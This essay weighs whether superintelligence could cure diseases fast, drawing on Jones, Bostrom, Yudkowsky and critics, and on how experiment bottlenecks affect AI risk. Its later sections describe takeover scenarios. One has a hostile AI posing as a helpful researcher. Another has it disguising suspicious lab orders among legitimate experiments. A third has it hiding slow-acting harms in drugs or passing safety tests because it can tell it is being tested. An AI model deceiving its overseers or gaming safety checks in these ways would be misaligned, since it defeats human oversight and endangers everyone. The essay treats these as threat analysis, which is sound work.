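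In the 1990s, researchers testing HIV drugs began to measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting for them to fall ill or die, which shortened trials from years to months. If a similar shortcut halved the six years of waiting in the ten-year project, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 1.67 times to 3.33 times. But before researchers could rely on the virus measurements, they had to compare them with what had happened to earlier patients, which took years of waiting.

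The essay's author guesses that θ lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly for reasons that don't apply to medicine. When an AI program becomes twice as efficient, developers can run twice as many experiments on the same computers, but a better theory of cancer doesn't make tumours grow faster. In principle, enough AI systems could also do a computer's calculations by reasoning through them, but no amount of reasoning could supply a missing measurement from a patient.

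A reader of the essay objected to the whole approach by imagining that one slow man, Bob, did all the world's AI research. By the same calculation, billions of superintelligences could do research only about four times as fast as Bob, which is absurd, because today's researchers already work far faster than that. The calculation wrongly assumes that people and equipment are always in balance at the start. This is less of a problem for Jones, who begins with what laboratories actually spend on each, but it shows how much the answer depends on the starting point as well as on θ.

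The bottlenecks also differ between fields. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software enormously, and drug development perhaps only modestly. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also find that the benefits of AI vary by field and by stage of research. They think today's tools, such as AlphaFold, help more with design than with choosing a question. A single θ for all of science is therefore a poor guide to any particular disease.

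### Are ideas getting harder to find?

These figures describe the moment when AI arrives. A century of progress also requires later discoveries, which may be harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep incomes growing at the same rate. They also found falling returns in medical research.

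At that rate, keeping up today's pace for a century would require about 200 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. In Jones's model this corresponds to φ being less than 1, and he concludes that a burst of AI progress will probably speed up growth more at first than later. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that we have already added a great many researchers, which is a related difficulty for anyone who expects more researchers to mean more growth.

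But a superintelligence might be less affected than people are by ideas getting harder to find. Jones thinks people struggle partly because knowledge keeps growing while one person can still learn only so much. Scientists are specialising more and more, and a study Jones described in the talk found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents had. This "pivot penalty" was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

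A system that knew every field wouldn't have this problem. If specialisation explains much of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, a superintelligence could reverse a lot of it just by reading. Reading won't help if the decline comes from the fact that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Drug companies' move from stomach ulcers to Alzheimer's disease seems to fit the second explanation better, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

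### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for more researchers duplicating each other's work.

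Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or less than 50% in a decade. Even in the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches human effort, which multiplies it by about ten million over a decade. If research required only thinking, the paper's model would predict more than 300 years of progress in that decade.

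MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research requires more than thinking, but they argue that AI could reuse old data, simulate some experiments and plan the others extremely well. When experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones. To be cautious, they assume that the need for experiments and equipment raises the required research effort another tenfold, to about 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten million.

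The factor of ten is the weakest part of the argument. It is based on the assumption that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, whereas in Jones's model that shortage limits total progress. If AI could take over only a quarter of human tasks, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would give less than four times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse may be right that the limit is much higher, but in their calculation they assume this without showing it.

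They also reply that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. They say there could be a century of progress in a decade even if medicine made none, as long as fields like mathematics and computer science advanced enough. They name drug development as a field that would speed up less. So even if their forecast is right, we can't infer from it when anyone would cure cancer.

Jones thinks an average of this kind is misleading, because slow fields hold back the benefits of fast ones. For example, a person with a perfect heart can still die of liver failure. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of deaths at every age and someone cures it completely. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so cutting that risk by a quarter is like being 3.3 years younger. Life expectancy would rise by only roughly that much, because people would still die of other causes. Amodei's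 longer lifespans would require progress against nearly every major disease at about the same time.

A speed-up far below tenfold would still matter. Productivity in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year. If AI made it grow 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6% a year, people would be nearly 50 times as rich after 150 years, instead of about 15 times. This speed-up is small compared with the forecasts of Amodei or of MacAskill and Moorhouse, but Jones points out that historians would still say AI had made a huge difference.

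### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but very little about how hard particular technologies would be to build. Many forecasters assume that huge numbers of brilliant AI workers could produce almost anything within a few years. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but doubts that a shortage of clever workers is the only thing holding back the most ambitious technologies.

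It proposes choosing a specific technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and then estimating how long the work would take or what it would need. The only public example it found is Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and calculated that it could double in size within weeks.

This kind of reasoning has sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make its point, and that the failures might look much worse. Medicine is also a harder case, because Tsiolkovsky already knew the relevant physics, but nobody knows what would stop Alzheimer's disease, so nobody can calculate how long it would take to find out.

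The shortest time a cure could take is easier to estimate, because we know roughly how long the physical steps last. Suppose that on its first day a superintelligence names a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy people in their sixties. Animal safety tests might take a year and the first human trial another. Researchers might then follow participants for five years to see who develops the disease, and the regulator might take a year to review the results. The drug would reach patients after eight years.

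The minimum time is far shorter for a treatment like the Philadelphia baby's gene-editing therapy, which took six months without a superintelligence. An AI that did the design work instantly might save some of that time, but much of the rest would be manufacturing and safety tests.

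## What does this mean for the risks of superintelligence?

If a superintelligence could find a cure in a week by reading, it could probably find other inventions just as fast, including ones that would help it overpower people. Some writers conclude that nobody should build such a system. Others conclude that with every year of waiting, tens of millions of people die whom its cures could have saved. Both conclusions depend partly on how much a superintelligence could do without experiments.

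### From the FedEx story to "diamondoid bacteria"

The FedEx story that Kelly mocked comes from a chapter Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the academic essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wanted to show how quickly an AI that could only send messages might obtain powerful technology, and he guessed it would take about a week from the day the AI could predict how proteins fold. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would get roughly 19,000 years of thinking in that week. Yudkowsky admitted that the plan was only his own idea, and suggested that anyone with that much time might find a better one.

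In 2022 he told the story again in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone. This time the proteins build machines he calls "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. He called this a lower bound, meaning a real superintelligence would find something at least as good. He also said that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes, and that he had heard this less often since AlphaFold. In his 2025 book with Soares, the AI in the story takes much longer. It uses laboratories and human helpers, and people give it more computers because they need it to find cures.

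titotal, the physicist who analysed the falling apple, looked into the 2022 version in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" appeared in no scientific paper that titotal could find, but scientists have worked on a related idea. Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. In the 1990s Eric Drexler proposed tiny factories that would instead push each piece into place. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build one, mainly out of diamond. They planned to get single reactions to work first, then assemble complicated structures, then do this on a large scale, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. By 2023 titotal considered this research "fairly dead", although a reader knew of two or possibly three companies still working on it.

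Other readers replied that Drexler had chosen diamond as a deliberately hard test, so failure with diamond gives little reason to expect failure with easier materials. An AI might also start from living cells, which already copy themselves. Only a few people ever worked on diamond factories, so their slow progress is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders go further and say the diamond machines were only an example. One reader compared this to a passenger who warns that the ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer shows they won't, says the ship will hit a sandbank instead. Another answered that the passenger had been worried about a saboteur all along, and the boilers were just one thing a saboteur might use.

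Both have a point, but the failure of one example matters less the more alternatives there are. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a decisive technology, each with a 20% chance of being practical. The chance that at least one is practical is 89%, and ruling out one route lowers it only to 87%. With only three routes, ruling out one lowers the chance from 49% to 36%. Yudkowsky presumably chose diamond machines because they looked promising, so their failure should lower the chance a little more than in these examples.

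### Could it work the first time?

The more general objection is that nobody could build an entirely new kind of machine without testing the parts. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* disputes the first step of the story. Yudkowsky took the reliable folding of natural proteins as a sign that the problem is manageable, but it is little evidence about proteins in general because evolution kept only the proteins that fold.

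The reply is that a designer can stick to proteins whose behaviour it can predict, and it needs only one design that works. Human designers already benefit from this. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington used AI to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, and about 19% of the designs worked in the laboratory, a much higher share than with earlier methods.

That is impressive for a single part, but a machine needs many. Suppose it needs 20 new parts and each design has a 19% chance of working. If the AI orders 20 designs for each part, there is a 74% chance that every part has at least one working design. But the AI can't tell which designs work until somebody measures them, and if it picks one for each part at random, all 20 will work about once in 260 trillion attempts. If each design had a 99% chance of working, the whole set would work on the first attempt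 82% of the time. This ignores the problem of getting the parts to work together. So to succeed on the first attempt, a superintelligence would have to raise the success rate for each part from something like 19% to something like 99% without new measurements.

People who find this plausible sometimes imagine 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years with perfect memories, and ask whether they would fail. A sceptic replied that those engineers still wouldn't know how many fingers he was holding behind his back. Which comparison fits better depends on whether the AI has enough computing power to work out the missing facts from known physics. It may for many molecules. But if nobody has ever made a machine's parts, the AI would have no measurements it could use to find where its approximations go wrong.

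An AI might not need to succeed on its first attempt, though. If a batch of proteins did nothing, the failure would look like any other failed experiment, and the AI could order another batch. The scenario would then take months or years instead of a week, and it would support the claim that an AI could succeed by directing experiments rather than the claim that reading is enough.

### Would slow experiments keep us safe?

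A hostile AI could skip the trials that protect patients, which for rentosertib will take about eight years.

Causing harm may also require less knowledge than curing. To cure a disease, somebody has to find out which process in the body is at fault and correct it without damaging the others. A poisoner can ignore both problems, and people used arsenic as a poison for centuries before anyone knew how it killed. But harming some people is much easier than defeating everyone. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to carry out its plan while people fought back, and keep its power stations and chip factories running. That might take as much new knowledge as a difficult cure.

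A superintelligence might not need new technology to be dangerous. It could steal money, break into computers or persuade people to help it, and companies and governments may hand important work to AI anyway. Some people who worry about AI therefore think the argument about nanotechnology hardly matters. They expect weaker systems to be running much of the economy before any AI can invent nanoscale machines.

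An AI could also wait ten years for experiments to finish, because it doesn't age as a patient does. It could spend those years as a helpful medical researcher while it learned what it needed. A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* thought that a patient AI could tolerate simulations that took months, as long as nobody noticed. The reader added that over several years it might have to compete with other AIs, some of which might make attempts that were unlikely to succeed. Companies also replace their models often, so an AI might not expect to be running in ten years.

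On the other hand, every experiment needs materials, equipment and usually people, any of whom might notice something wrong. Many companies that make DNA to order check what their customers ask for. In the trial that gave novices mid-2025 AI models, very few completed the main laboratory tasks, so a hostile AI would probably need skilled helpers or very good robots, which are harder to find discreetly. The chance of being noticed also depends heavily on the number of experiments. The table shows the chance that somebody notices at least one suspicious order if each has the same small chance of standing out.

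| Orders needed | 1% chance per order | 5% chance per order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Checks on orders would almost never catch a superintelligence that could do everything with one delivery, as in the FedEx story, but even poor checks would probably catch something if it needed a hundred deliveries. This higher chance of detection is the best reason to think that the need for experiments makes us safer.

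The table is too optimistic in treating the orders as independent. An AI that found a good disguise for one order could use it for all of them. It could also mix its own experiments with thousands of legitimate ones. And people would have to act on what they noticed, which is harder if the AI has just produced a promising cancer drug.

Automation removes some of this protection. Amodei's virtual biologist would work faster if robots did everything, but people who load the chemicals can ask what the chemicals are for. A society that built large automated laboratories to get cures sooner would give a hostile AI much of what it would otherwise have to acquire secretly. Keeping people in charge of what the laboratories make could reduce the danger, though it would slow the work somewhat.

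### The argument from cures

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most careful case for building superintelligence fairly soon. Bostrom, a philosopher, warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it might destroy humanity, and he still takes that risk seriously. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

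His simplest model counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom assumes in his model that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that medical breakthroughs from slightly weaker AI would save few lives at first, because they would have to go through trials and then reach patients all over the world. Cures from a superintelligence would face the same delays unless people let it skip the trials. The next table shows the highest risk worth taking in his model, first if death rates fall immediately and then if they stay the same for ten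 years after the launch.

| Assumption | Cures at once | Cures after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | 97% | 96% |
| The same, but each later year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% | 31% |
| Life expectancy rises to only 60 years | 33% | 28% |

In the first row, slow trials make almost no difference, because ten years is very little compared with 1,400. Showing that cures would take a decade therefore doesn't refute Bostrom. The result depends far more on whether a superintelligence could end ageing at all, and on how much people care about years in the distant future.

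Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. In the basic version of this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, people should wait almost nine years and launch at 32%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should launch at 19%.

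Those are averages, and people's interests differ. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then by the same formula someone with 70 years left should wait until it reaches 11%, while someone with eight years left should accept 54%. Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry, and he thinks society has a reason to launch sooner if it gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

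He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. He says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Who is left out of the sum?

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation ignores future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work treated as enormously important. Extinction would prevent them from ever existing. The model treats a 32% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 32% of people, though humanity would survive the second. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent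 before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible view, and so worth working out separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but another participant predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed and forget the conditions attached to it.

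Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for waiting if waiting makes extinction less likely. Bostrom lists ways a pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Neither he nor Haggstrom shows how likely those outcomes are.

### Could we get the cures another way?

Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who runs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the medical half of the argument. Her scepticism is to be expected, since her institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, but she also lost a parent to cancer and has worked on clinical trials. In *AI vs Cancer*, she suggests asking whether a lack of intelligence is holding up each problem and, if so, whether today's AI could already solve it. According to her institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she thinks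 biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold up cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. She would rather spend money on practical tools for drug development and trials. The interviewer in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* presents her view as a warning that companies may be using a false promise to justify a dangerous race.

Transformer describes biotech companies that are already running large numbers of experiments to produce data for future AI. One investor in the field now prefers companies with a new way to collect data nobody has. Today's AI can use this data as it arrives, without anyone building a superintelligence first.

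This matters for Bostrom's argument because delaying superintelligence by a year delays cures by a year only if all the other research has to wait for it. Suppose a cure for Alzheimer's disease needs ten years of measurements from patients and then a superintelligence to make sense of them. If researchers start measuring now, a superintelligence that arrives in three years and one that arrives in ten would produce the cure at about the same time. But if researchers need a superintelligence to tell them what to measure, each year they wait for it would delay the cure by a year. Amodei's view that a few very able people make most discoveries suggests that researchers would have to wait, while Javorsky's view suggests that they could start now. The answer probably varies between diseases.

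Bostrom's own models also give some support to spending more on ordinary medicine. He imagines that people become confident that a treatment will arrive within five years, without superintelligence, and cut the death rate from ageing by 90%. Waiting 50 years to make AI safer would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would today.

*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* proposes redirecting the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now spent on AI to ageing research, which its author estimates would increase that field's funding at least 100-fold. The plan is hard to take seriously because most of that money comes from investors who expect AI to earn profits in every industry. Governments could afford a much smaller increase, which might still pay for many of the missing measurements.

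Specialised programs like AlphaFold will struggle wherever nobody has collected the data, which is still a strong argument for a general system. A superintelligence could decide what to measure, invent the instruments and organise the trials, for every disease at once. But a system able to do all that would also have most of the abilities that takeover scenarios require, so specialised AI is safer partly because it can do less.

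### Testing and trust

In Bostrom's models, a superintelligence either kills everyone or helps us. There could also be a long period in which it seems helpful but nobody knows whether to trust it. Doctors would then have reason to test its drugs both because it might be mistaken and because it might be deceiving them.

A clinical trial is useful even if nobody trusts the drug's inventor, because it measures whether patients on the drug do better than those on placebo. But a trial detects only harms that appear while it lasts, and a superintelligence could hide a harm by choosing one that develops as slowly as the cancers diethylstilbestrol caused. People might want to test its drugs for longer than drugs designed by humans, so an AI that nobody trusted could still save years in finding a drug but would save few in testing it.

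A superintelligence could try to earn trust by correctly predicting the results of hundreds of trials. That would show that it understood medicine, but not that it was honest, because a dishonest system waiting for a better opportunity would make the same predictions as an honest one. Researchers could not tell the two apart by their predictions, however many they collected, so they would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to inspect what the system was computing.

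Bostrom includes safety tests in one of his models and assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same throughout, a system with an 80% risk would pass five tests about once in 3,000 attempts. One with a 20% risk would pass all five 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Five passes would therefore rule out a system with an 80% risk but hardly distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one. A system that could tell when it was being tested might pass every test, whatever its risk.

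Some patients would not want to wait. A person with a few months to live might reasonably take an untested drug from a machine nobody fully trusts, just as Bostrom's heart patient might choose the operation. But a patient who makes that choice risks only their own life, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who are ill and would rather wait. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. According to Transformer, she wrote that she would wait longer for a cure, even if it meant losing her fertility, to let people approach AI more carefully.
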